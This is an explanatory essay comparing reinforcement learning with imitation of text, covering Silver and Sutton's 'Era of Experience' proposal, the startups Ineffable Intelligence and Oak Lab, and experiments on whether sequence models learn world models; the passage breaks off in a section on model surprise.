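# Learning from experience versus imitating text: the reinforcement-learning case and the replies to it

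## Learning from reward and learning from text: the background

Reinforcement learning and imitation learning are two ways of teaching an AI system to act. In imitation learning, engineers collect records of what people wrote or did in given situations and adjust the system until it reproduces them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system acts by trial and error, receives a number (the reward) that measures how things turned out, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their abilities from imitating human text. Some leading RL researchers, above all Richard Sutton and David Silver, argue that systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions will overtake systems built on text. Other researchers answer that a model of human text is the best starting point for such learning.

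### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are usually a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs the model through a huge body of mostly human text and scores each prediction with a loss:

L = −Σ log p(next token | tokens so far)

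Suppose the text reads "the capital of France is Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8, that token adds −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, to the loss. If it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01, the token adds about 4.6. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. The text doesn't need to be labelled by hand, because it already contains the next token.

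The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 70 of 100 writers continue a sentence one way and 30 another way, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give the lowest loss, whichever group is right.

Pretraining on text is imitation in a fairly strict sense. The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, takes pairs of a situation s and the action a that an expert took there, and minimises −E[log π(a | s)], where π(a | s) is the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action. *LM-GRASP* (2026), which applies the method to job scheduling, writes the loss this way. If s is the text so far and a is the next token, the same formula gives the pretraining loss. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) makes this substitution, treating each token produced as an action that lengthens the text and the longer text as the next situation. Sutton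 told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that language models learn from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did".

A well-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that small errors can build up. A self-driving car that has learned only from good drivers has few examples of what to do when it is halfway onto the verge, so a small steering error can put it in a position where it has little to copy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies the same problem in language models, which must continue text they have produced themselves. How much the problem matters there is less clear. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* attributes the drift seen in practice more to imperfect training than to any basic limit of next-token prediction. But the 2025 paper finds that when no setting of the network can match the source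 of the text exactly, better algorithms can reduce the build-up of errors, though efficient ones can do so only up to a point.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

In RL, an agent repeatedly receives an observation from its environment, chooses an action, and gets back a new observation and a reward. This stream of observations, actions and rewards is the agent's experience. In *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton limits the word "experience" to an agent's ordinary interaction with the world. By that definition, learning from examples labeled with the right answer involves no experience, because it depends on special training data that the agent would never encounter in its normal work.

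The reward measures how well the agent did but doesn't show what it should have done. The agent has to try another action to find out whether it would have been better, so it must sometimes pass up the action that currently looks best. A system that learns by imitation doesn't have this problem, because every training example includes the answer to imitate.

The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards. Usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now.

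Most of the field's terms describe parts an agent might use to do this. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each state. The value function estimates the return to expect from a state. A world model predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action, so an agent that has one can compare plans before acting. Sutton's standard agent has all three, plus a perception component that condenses past observations into a representation of the current state.

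The value function deals with an awkward fact about reward, which is that it often comes late. A chess player gets nothing until the game ends, perhaps 40 moves after the decision that settled it. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped to invent, gets round the wait by correcting each estimate with the one that follows it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current state, s′ the next one, r the reward received on the way and α a small number that sets the speed of learning. If a chess program's reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and γ = 1, then V is its estimated chance of winning. Suppose V is 0.5 for the current position and 0.7 for the position the program reaches by capturing a piece. The capture brings no reward, so r = 0 and the bracket comes to 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. With α = 0.1, the new value of the earlier position is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52.

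The program has learned something before the game is over. The 0.2 rise in the estimate also immediately reinforces the move that caused it, as Sutton explained to Patel. The 0.7 is only an estimate and may be wrong, but the last estimate in each game is corrected against the real result. Over many games, the effect of those results spreads back through the estimates, one position at a time, towards the opening.

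A single reward carries little information about the world, and Sutton does not claim that reward alone is enough to learn a world model. In his account, the agent learns its model from everything it observes. After each action, it can compare what it observes with what it predicted, whether or not it also received a reward.

### One chess position, two lessons

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, put small language models through the whole modern training sequence, using chess moves instead of words. In one of their positions, White has a queen on f3 and a knight on g5. Black's king is still on e8, and only the king defends the pawn on f7. Taking that pawn with the queen is checkmate, because the knight protects the queen.

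An imitator learns what people play in this position. If the games come from strong players, nearly all of them took the pawn, so the imitator will put nearly all its probability on that move. If half the players missed the mate and retreated the knight, the imitator minimizes its loss by giving the retreat a probability of one half. It may also learn subtler patterns that help it predict people's moves, for instance that players who opened badly are more likely to miss the mate. The loss does not measure whether one move is better than another.

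A reward-learner starting from random play has a few dozen legal moves to try, so sooner or later it captures on f7, the game ends, and it receives a reward of 1. Its estimate of the position's value goes up, and its policy shifts towards the capture. It needed no human games to learn this, and it still has no information about what people usually play here. If the win had been ten moves deep, random play might have taken a very long time to find it.

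The measured results concern a harder puzzle. After pretraining on human games, one of the models put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move and almost none on the right one. Fine-tuning on worked examples spread the probability over many moves, but the right move's share stayed low. Shen and colleagues then trained the model with RL on other puzzles, giving a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. Over 750 training steps, the right move in the test puzzle became the most probable, although the model had never trained on that puzzle. A second wrong move also kept a good share of the probability, and on hard puzzles generally, they found that RL strengthened wrong moves as well as uncovering right ones. RL started from the weights learned by imitation, so the model used the two methods in sequence, which is also how developers build language models.

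### How developers make a current language model

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, notes that a base model continues a user's text instead of answering it. Given a question, the model may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects instructions paired with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. The loss is essentially the same as in pretraining, but the text is much smaller in volume and more carefully selected. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both stages as relying mainly on imitation. Many of the responses now come from other models, so the model imitates people somewhat indirectly.

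In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's own answers and mark the one they prefer. In the usual version, the developer trains a second network to predict these preferences and uses its score as the reward. Later methods that need less compute, such as direct preference optimisation, train the model on the comparisons without the second network. The model is now learning from its own answers, but the signal is still a person's opinion of an answer or a network's prediction of that opinion.

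RL with verifiable rewards bases the reward on a check instead of an opinion. The model attempts a task, and a program checks whether the final answer matches or the software tests pass. Shen and colleagues used a common algorithm for this called group relative policy optimisation. The model makes eight attempts at one problem, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If two succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The algorithm subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failures less likely. The group average serves as the baseline for judging each attempt, roughly as a value function does in other RL algorithms.

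If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A network with random weights would almost always fail because it would output random tokens. Shen and colleagues give this as the reason RL on language models always starts from a pretrained model.

The standard order is imitation first and reward afterwards, but the details vary. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two recent models aimed largely at coding, describes "imitation learning stages" followed by RL that uses only verifiable rewards, with no round of training on human preferences in between.

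Most developers do not report how much computing time they spend on each kind of training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) is an exception, and gives figures for Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the version with 32 billion weights, everything up to and including a first round of supervised fine-tuning took 1,120,912 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). Preference tuning and RL with verifiable rewards, for the variant that reasons at length before answering, took another 96,561, or about 8% of the total.

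The 8% covers only the final training runs of one open project, and the share in the strongest commercial models may be much larger. Computing time also doesn't measure how much a stage improves the model. Morrison and colleagues report that RL with verifiable rewards raised instruction-following scores by 8 to 13 points over the preference-tuned models, and complex reasoning scores by 5 or 6. Generating the model's practice attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, used 87% of the energy of these last two stages. The processors that updated the model sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for new attempts.

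So the systems that Sutton criticises already learn partly from reward, and hardly anyone defends imitation alone. The RL case contains four separate claims, which need separate evidence. The disagreement is over how much of a system's learning should come from its own experience, whether imitation of text should come first, and what should happen after release. At present, a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. If a user tells the model about a client's habits, it will take them into account while they remain in its input. When the conversation ends, that information is lost unless other software has saved it and puts it back. The kind of agent Sutton has in mind has no final training stage, and its weights change as it learns on the job.

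## What the proposal says and who makes it

In April 2025, Sutton and his former student David Silver, who was then at Google DeepMind, described this kind of agent in a short paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They predict that AI systems will come to learn mostly from their own experience, and that this will take them past human ability in many fields. The paper is a chapter for an MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*, which was still forthcoming when Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, reported on the paper. It is a position paper with no new experiments, so its evidence comes from systems that Silver, Sutton and others had already described.

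### Simulation, human data, experience

Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into three periods. In the era of simulation, RL agents learned in games and other simulators. They matched or beat people at tasks including backgammon, Go, chess, poker and StarCraft II. Each task was closed and had one exactly defined reward, such as winning the game. These methods did not carry over to the real world, where many things matter at once and nobody has defined how to score them.

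In the era of human data, researchers solved the problem of breadth by training one model on a huge body of text. Such a model can write a poem, work through a physics problem and summarise a legal document, and most of the field dropped the older RL methods in favour of this approach. Silver and Sutton think that in doing so the field lost a way for systems to discover things for themselves. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play, and Silver and Sutton see no comparable way for a system that copies people to make discoveries.

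They also describe the parts of the RL agent that fell out of use. Once people rated a model's answers, developers needed a value function less. Knowledge taken from text reduced the need to explore, and a model that reasoned in human terms seemed to need a world model less.

The era of experience is supposed to combine the breadth of language models with the older agents' ability to discover things. Silver and Sutton thought in 2025 that it might already have begun. Their examples include AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem prover that by their account started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more, and DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason at length through RL. Both systems started from human material. The paper also charts the share of the field's effort that goes into RL across the three periods, but Silver and Sutton call the chart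 a sketch.

### What an experiential agent would be like

Silver and Sutton want an agent to have a single long stream of experience that lasts for months or years, whereas a chatbot mostly deals with one conversation at a time. One of their examples is a health agent connected to a user's wearable devices. It follows the user's sleep, activity and diet over many months and adjusts its advice to the trends it finds. An agent like this can also accept a short-term drawback for a later benefit. For example, it might recommend a hard week of training that leaves the user tired at first but fitter a month later.

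The agent should also be able to act outside a chat window. It could run code, or use a computer through the same screen and controls as a person. A science agent could operate a telescope remotely or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. When the paper came out, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had only recently shown prototypes of agents that use a computer as a person does.

Silver and Sutton argue that rewards should be grounded, meaning that they should measure what an action brought about rather than a person's advance judgement of it. In their example, an expert can rate a cake recipe highly without anyone baking it. If the user bakes the cake and reports whether it was tasty, the signal still comes from a person, but it describes a consequence. They argue that raters can only reward what they recognise as good, so an agent trained on their advance judgements can't learn a better strategy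 that they undervalue. They also sketch how a network could fit grounded rewards to each user's goals by selecting and combining measurements.

The last feature is planning in terms of experience. Current reasoning models think by writing out intermediate steps in human language. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and they worry that a model trained on human reasoning picks up human mistakes. They suggest that a model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits living in things, and that one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world.

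Silver and Sutton argue that an agent should plan with a world model. Before recommending a local gym or a health podcast, a health agent would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep. It would then correct the model using the real measurements. They leave room for language models, which an agent could use to choose or evaluate the steps of its plan.

Some of this is already ordinary practice. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a language model a grounded reward when its code passes a test, but the attempts are short compared with the months-long streams the paper describes.

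### Four claims, and who holds them

The reinforcement-learning case consists of four claims, and people often argue about one as if it settled the others. The data claim is that most of what future AI systems learn will come from their own experience. The ceiling claim is that imitating people cannot by itself take a system far beyond them. The starting-point claim is that learning from experience should not begin with a model trained to imitate text. The online-learning claim is that a generally intelligent agent must keep changing its weights while it works.

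The people behind the proposal don't all hold the same views. Sutton gave his own in the interview with Patel in September 2025. In 2026 he and Khurram Javed, another former student, talked to two investors on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. The same two investors, Huang and Lin, describe its plans in an announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Their firm has invested in the company, so the announcement is evidence of what the company told its backers and of little else.

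| | Data claim | Ceiling claim | Starting-point claim | Online-learning claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton, 2025 | Yes | Yes, at first with a "likely" | No | Partly: changes in context also count |
| Sutton, interviewed by Patel, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in practice | Yes |
| Javed, interviewed by Sequoia Capital, 2026 | Yes | Yes, for new paradigms | Accepts pretraining, but not existing models | Yes |
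| Ineffable Intelligence, according to Huang and Lin | Yes, for everything it learns | "May" be true | Yes, in the strictest form | Apparently |

The data claim is the least disputed of the four. Patel, who argued the other side, said that defenders of language models would also expect most future computing power to go into learning from experience. But this is still a forecast, and in Olmo 3 the stages after imitation took only a small part of the computing time. Silver and Sutton write that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but cite no measurement. They concede that experience in the physical world, such as a drug trial, comes slowly. The claim seems likely to come true first in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an attempt in seconds or minutes.

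Silver and Sutton make the ceiling claim twice, much more strongly the second time. Near the beginning they write that imitation "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics. Later they write of models trained on human feedback that "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", but they offer no experiment to support this stronger statement. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports that Sutton gave a further reason in June 2026, arguing that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own outputs, and so cannot make real discoveries.

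The main disagreement is over the starting point. Silver and Sutton write that "today's technology", with well-chosen algorithms, is already a powerful enough foundation for what they propose. Five months later Patel asked Sutton whether a language model gives experiential learning a good prior, and Sutton said no. He argued that a prior must be a first guess at some truth, and that training on text supplies no truth to guess at. He called a system without a goal "exactly starting in the wrong place". The two statements may be compatible if "today's technology" means computers and RL algorithms more than language models, but the paper's examples of the new era are systems that first learned from people.

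Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice it has always turned out badly. He told Sequoia that prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends". He expects the useful prior knowledge to come eventually from other agents, because once one agent has learned about the world, its owners can copy it, and the copy can carry on learning from there without going back to the internet.

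Javed objects instead that models stop learning once training ends. He accepts the later training stages as well as pre-training, and told Sequoia, "We can do as much pre-training as we want." But his algorithms learn how fast each weight should change at the same time as they learn everything else, so he thinks developers would have to discard the existing weights and train a new foundation model with these algorithms from the beginning, though they could reuse the training text.

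According to its investors, Ineffable also drops human text. Huang and Lin sum up the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." *The Superlearner*, an announcement from Index Ventures, another investor, likewise describes a system that discovers all its knowledge "without relying on human data". As the investors describe it, Ineffable's agent would have to rediscover language for itself. Huang and Lin call the 2025 paper the company's north star, but the paper does not rule out human data. Silver and Sutton point out in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. Javed similarly wants agents to encounter human culture and learn from it.

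The paper takes a looser view of online learning than Sutton does when he speaks for himself. A footnote defines RL to include any adaptation to feedback, whether the agent's weights change or it adapts only in context. Sutton told Patel that what an agent learns on the job "just goes into the weights". Javed accepts that some information can stay in the context, as long as the weights can change too.

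These people mean different things when they predict that experience will supersede human data. In the 2025 paper, experience outgrows human data as a source of learning, which could happen within successors to today's language models. Sutton told Patel that he expects systems trained only from experience and computation to replace those that depend on human knowledge. He told Sequoia that language models "might be at risk", though he also called them an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimated that fluent language makes up perhaps a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. Javed plans to replace the learning algorithm, and Ineffable plans to do without inherited human knowledge altogether. A successful agent that began as a pretrained model and went on learning from experience would support the paper's view but count against the stricter ones.

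### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver's company is the better funded of the two. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company was formed in November 2025 and that Silver became a director on 16 January. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, in what Fortune (2026) called Europe's largest ever seed investment. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. The company does not appear to have published any research results, so the funding is evidence of investors' confidence in Silver but not yet of whether the method works.

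Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in the summer of 2026. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, both left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to start it. The lab's name recalls the agent design Sutton presented in a 2025 talk, *The Oak Architecture*. Javed told Sequoia that the team would start small and grow slowly.

The two companies seem to disagree about where an agent should get its experience. Huang and Lin write that Ineffable's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", which suggests an artificial environment, although the company's investors don't describe it. Sutton and Javed distrust artificial environments. Sutton told Sequoia that any simulation is tiny compared with the real world, and called synthetic data "a big mistake".

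Javed's example was a drone that has to find its way by echolocation, like a bat. Experts would have to work out how such a drone should fly before they could generate useful training data for it, while a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need the experts. Huang objected that some self-driving car companies had trained their systems mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that engineers had presumably kept correcting the simulator whenever it failed to match the road, and asked why the agent shouldn't do this itself. He accepts that practice in a simulator is useful, but wants the agent to learn its own simulator. His answer shows that simulation takes a lot of skilled labour, not that it fails, and a company with a billion dollars can pay for much of that labour.

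Oak Lab's stated goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology, since just holding a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton extrapolates that if computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needed 2,000 watts today would need 20 by then. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already use less than 2,000 watts, but neither has demonstrated such an agent.

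They have published a much smaller result about noise. Suppose an agent has ten inputs and only one helps it predict what comes next. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, adjusts all ten weights after each error, so it keeps fitting chance patterns in the other nine inputs. Sutton's older algorithm, IDBD, gives each weight its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in one update. The step size grows when successive corrections to the weight are in the same direction and shrinks when they are in opposite directions.

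Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) had already criticised common methods such as Adam for setting step sizes by rules of thumb, in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*. Oak Lab's first research post extends IDBD to neural networks. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that, in the lab's own tests, the new version learned the real pattern where the standard method failed to separate it from the noise. This result is still some way from an agent that can do a job. Javed expects the new methods to do worse than current ones before they do better, and he thinks this is why large laboratories with products to sell won't pursue them.

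## Whether language models have goals and a ground truth

Sutton's objection to starting from a language model rests on an argument he made piecemeal in the interview with Patel. He uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton calls a system with no goals "just a behaving system", and he doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal because the prediction doesn't change the world. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, because no answer is better than any other. He concludes that a language model can't provide prior knowledge, which would have to be a first guess at the right answer.

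### The argument from goals

By McCarthy's definition, a pure predictor isn't intelligent, but it could still be a useful part of an intelligent system. The world model in Sutton's own agent is one such part, since it learns mostly from what the agent observes and has no goal of its own.

When Patel suggested that next-token prediction was the model's goal, Sutton answered, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." This is true of pretraining, where the model predicts text that already exists and can't alter it. But when the model is in use, each token it produces becomes part of the text it continues, and a person or a program may act on it. For example, a program may run a command the model wrote and delete a file. Having such effects doesn't give the model a goal, though, since a falling rock also changes the world.

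The pretraining loss measures only success at prediction, and in that sense Sutton's premise holds. An imitator can still look as if it has a goal, as when a chess model trained on strong players' games captures a pawn and gives checkmate.

### Two kinds of truth

The step from "no goal" to "no truth" is the weaker one. In the same interview, Sutton gave two examples of ground truth, meaning a correct answer that a system can check itself against. One is reward, which shows whether an action was good. The other is what happens after an agent makes a prediction, which shows whether the prediction was right. The second doesn't require a goal, since a forecaster can be wrong about the rain without caring whether it rains.

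Pretraining also checks predictions against outcomes, since the text contains the token that came next. Patel put this to Sutton, who replied that the next token is what the model should say, and "not what the world will give them in response". So his objection is that pretraining checks the model against what people write, whether or not they are right. Where they are right, their text matches the world, and a model that predicts it well also has correct information about the world.

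Much text doesn't fit Sutton's reply, which treats every token as something a person chose to do. A terminal log contains the command a programmer typed, followed by the computer's output. A drug trial report describes the treatment and then what happened to the patients. In such texts, the tokens after the action record its consequence, and the model lowers its loss by predicting it.

Records of consequences can still mislead. Houses burn more often in stories where someone calls the fire brigade than in other stories, but the call doesn't cause the fire. A model could predict these stories very well and still be wrong about what a phone call would do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that learning to predict plausible sequences does not necessarily mean learning accurately how the world responds to actions. Text supplies some prior knowledge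 about the world, but experiments have to show how good that knowledge is.

### A goal added after pretraining

Patel also asked why developers couldn't add the goal later. He said a model that had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton accepted that such a model could have the goal of finding a proof. But he thought mathematics was a special case, because working out the consequences of assumptions is "more like standard planning", whereas "the empirical world has to be learned".

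A proof checker has all the rules, so a system can find out whether a step is valid without observing anything outside the computer. But nobody can work out from known rules whether a new drug will lower blood pressure. A system's gold medal in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the same training would produce a good doctor.

Still, Sutton's answer is a partial concession, because the charge that language models have no goal now applies only to pretraining, which developers routinely follow with reinforcement learning. Programming, one of the main uses of RL with verifiable rewards, also fits both sides of his distinction. Whether a program passes its tests depends partly on logic and partly on facts such as how a library behaves or how much memory the machine has, which an agent may discover only by running the program.

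A harder question is whether adding a goal late in training can fix a representation that the model learned without one. The answer depends on what the network has already learned from prediction, which researchers have mostly studied in small environments where they know the truth exactly.

### A board the model never saw

When Patel said that language models had the best world models yet built, Sutton replied that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. The two may have meant different things by "world model". Sutton means a model of what follows an action. Many researchers mean an internal representation of the current state of the world, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves the world's structure.

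The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs to trap and flip lines of their opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on lists of moves written as the names of squares. The training data for this network, Othello-GPT, included neither the board nor the rules. After 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

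They then looked for the board inside the network using probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Their best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Simpler linear probes got at least 20% wrong, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they had been looking for the wrong categories. The network has a linear representation of whether each disc is "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move.

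A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed, then checked whether the predicted moves fit the new board. Across 1,000 ordinary positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors after the change. The network's original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered boards. The method worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, where the corresponding averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

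The Othello result is good evidence against the view that sequence prediction learns only surface patterns. To keep track of the board, the network has to compute the consequences of actions, namely which discs each move flips. But Othello is an unusually favourable case because it has a few exact rules and the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas text leaves out most of the world it describes.

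### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a network can do well on such tests and still represent its world poorly. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, based on taxi data. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One model, trained on shortest routes, almost always chose a legal turn, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible. A probe identified the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time.

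They then tested whether the model treated an intersection as the same place when a taxi reached it by different routes. If the destination is also the same, the same onward journeys should be possible. On a scale where the true map scores 1, this model scored 0.10. The researchers also reconstructed a map from the directions another of their models gave, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors couldn't explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map.

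The problem showed when the researchers added detours. Without them, 99% of the shortest-route model's journeys were valid. That fell to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and to 8% when they replaced 10%.

A model trained on random walks through the city did far better, and still completed 74% of its journeys when detours replaced three-quarters of its turns. Likewise, in Othello, the network trained on random games recovered the board well by these measures, while one trained on championship games did not.

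All these networks minimised the same kind of loss and none had a goal, so the lack of a goal can't explain why some did better than others. The range of situations in the data is a more likely explanation. The random walks also supplied more data, 4.7 billion tokens against 120 million for the shortest routes. But a third model, with as many weights as the random-walk model and trained on 1.7 billion tokens of slightly varied shortest routes, did about as badly as the shortest-route model. Sutton has a better argument here than the one about goals, because the shortest-route models show the familiar weakness of behaviour cloning, while an agent that tries things for itself will see plenty of mistakes and recoveries.

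### Planets without gravity

In a second test, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The network's answers implied a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force didn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

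Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models the positions in five solar systems, with ten force values for each, and asked for the missing values. The results were mostly poor. The trial was small, developers have since replaced these models, and the researchers didn't tell the models that the values were forces.

The orbit result that people often cite against language models doesn't fit Sutton's argument very neatly. The main network learned from the motion of planets, with no human opinion in its data. Training compared its predictions with what happened and adjusted its weights. This gave it ground truth in Sutton's sense, but still didn't produce Newton's law. The network couldn't act, for instance by pushing a planet and observing how the orbit changed, and the experiment can't show whether this would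 have helped.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network had to learn which bins were close together in space, and it never fully did. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

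The network now predicted orbits well, but by a method closer to Kepler's than to Newton's. Given 100 past positions, it encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues gave it only the last two positions, it encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999, but its predictions were worse because it could no longer reduce the effect of noise by fitting a curve through many points. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour fitting an ellipse, even though that network represents the force less well.

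Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. This supports another claim Sutton made to Patel, that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it has seen but has no tendency to find one that generalises well, so researchers have to adjust the system until it does. He said this of deep learning as a whole, and it would apply equally to an agent that used gradient descent to learn its world model from experience.

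### Whether later training repairs the representation

The evidence on whether later training can make up for the lack of a goal in pretraining is mixed and mostly indirect. In one set of tests, Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them to answer new questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs. A pretrained transformer answered that question correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network trained from random weights. The pretrained network had learned something from prediction, without a goal, that helped it with a later task.

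But in other results from the same paper, a network trained to draw the whole board often drew the wrong one, though the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the right one. The network had apparently kept enough of the board to predict the next move and lost some of the rest. In the planet experiment, further training on true forces didn't produce a consistent law of gravity.

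In all these cases the later training used correct answers, whereas RL would use rewards. The chess experiment by Shen and colleagues did use rewards, with mixed results on hard puzzles. None of these experiments compares a representation trained toward a goal only later with one trained toward a goal from the start, which is the comparison required to test Sutton's claim. They also don't settle whether pretraining is useful in another way, by helping a model find its first successes.

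### Training a language model to predict consequences

In 2026 researchers have been training language models to make the predictions that Sutton says they lack. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as one that predicts the environment's next observation from the interaction so far and the agent's current action. It covers seven domains, including web browsing, Android phones and the command line. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model has to work out from the array sizes that the computer will run out of memory, then predict the error message. The computer produces that message, so the model is predicting how the world will respond to an action.

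Sutton also told Patel that a language model has no prediction of how a person will respond to what it says. Patel objected that you can ask it for one. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) makes this prediction part of training. In simulated customer-service work, the model considers several replies the user might give, predicts one, and earns a reward if the prediction is close enough to the reply that follows.

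*MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts the results of machine-learning experiments so that an agent can decide which ones are worth running. The developers collected attempts from five agent models on 17 tasks and deliberately kept the failures. A model trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where a warning would be most useful. The taxi models trained only on efficient routes had a similar weakness.

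This work supports Sutton's criticism of pretraining, but it counts against his view that language models are the wrong starting point. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) agrees with him that ordinary pretraining teaches a model only how text continues and doesn't directly train it on how actions change an environment. But the researchers give existing language models that training instead of starting again. The paper also examines an assumption behind much of this work, that agents act more effectively when they predict changes more accurately. The taxi models are a reason for caution, because they predicted the next turn almost perfectly and still got lost after a detour.

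### Surprise in the context and in the weights

Sutton judges whether a system makes real predictions by whether it can be surprised. He accepted that language models could correctly answer a question about what a user might say next. But he told Patel that if something else happened, "they will not change because an unexpected thing has happened".

The pretraining loss already measures the surprise of each token as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The same measure works for any event to which a model gives a probability. Suppose a customer service model gives a 0.9 probability that a customer will accept a refund and 0.1 that they will refuse. If the customer refuses, the surprise is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3.

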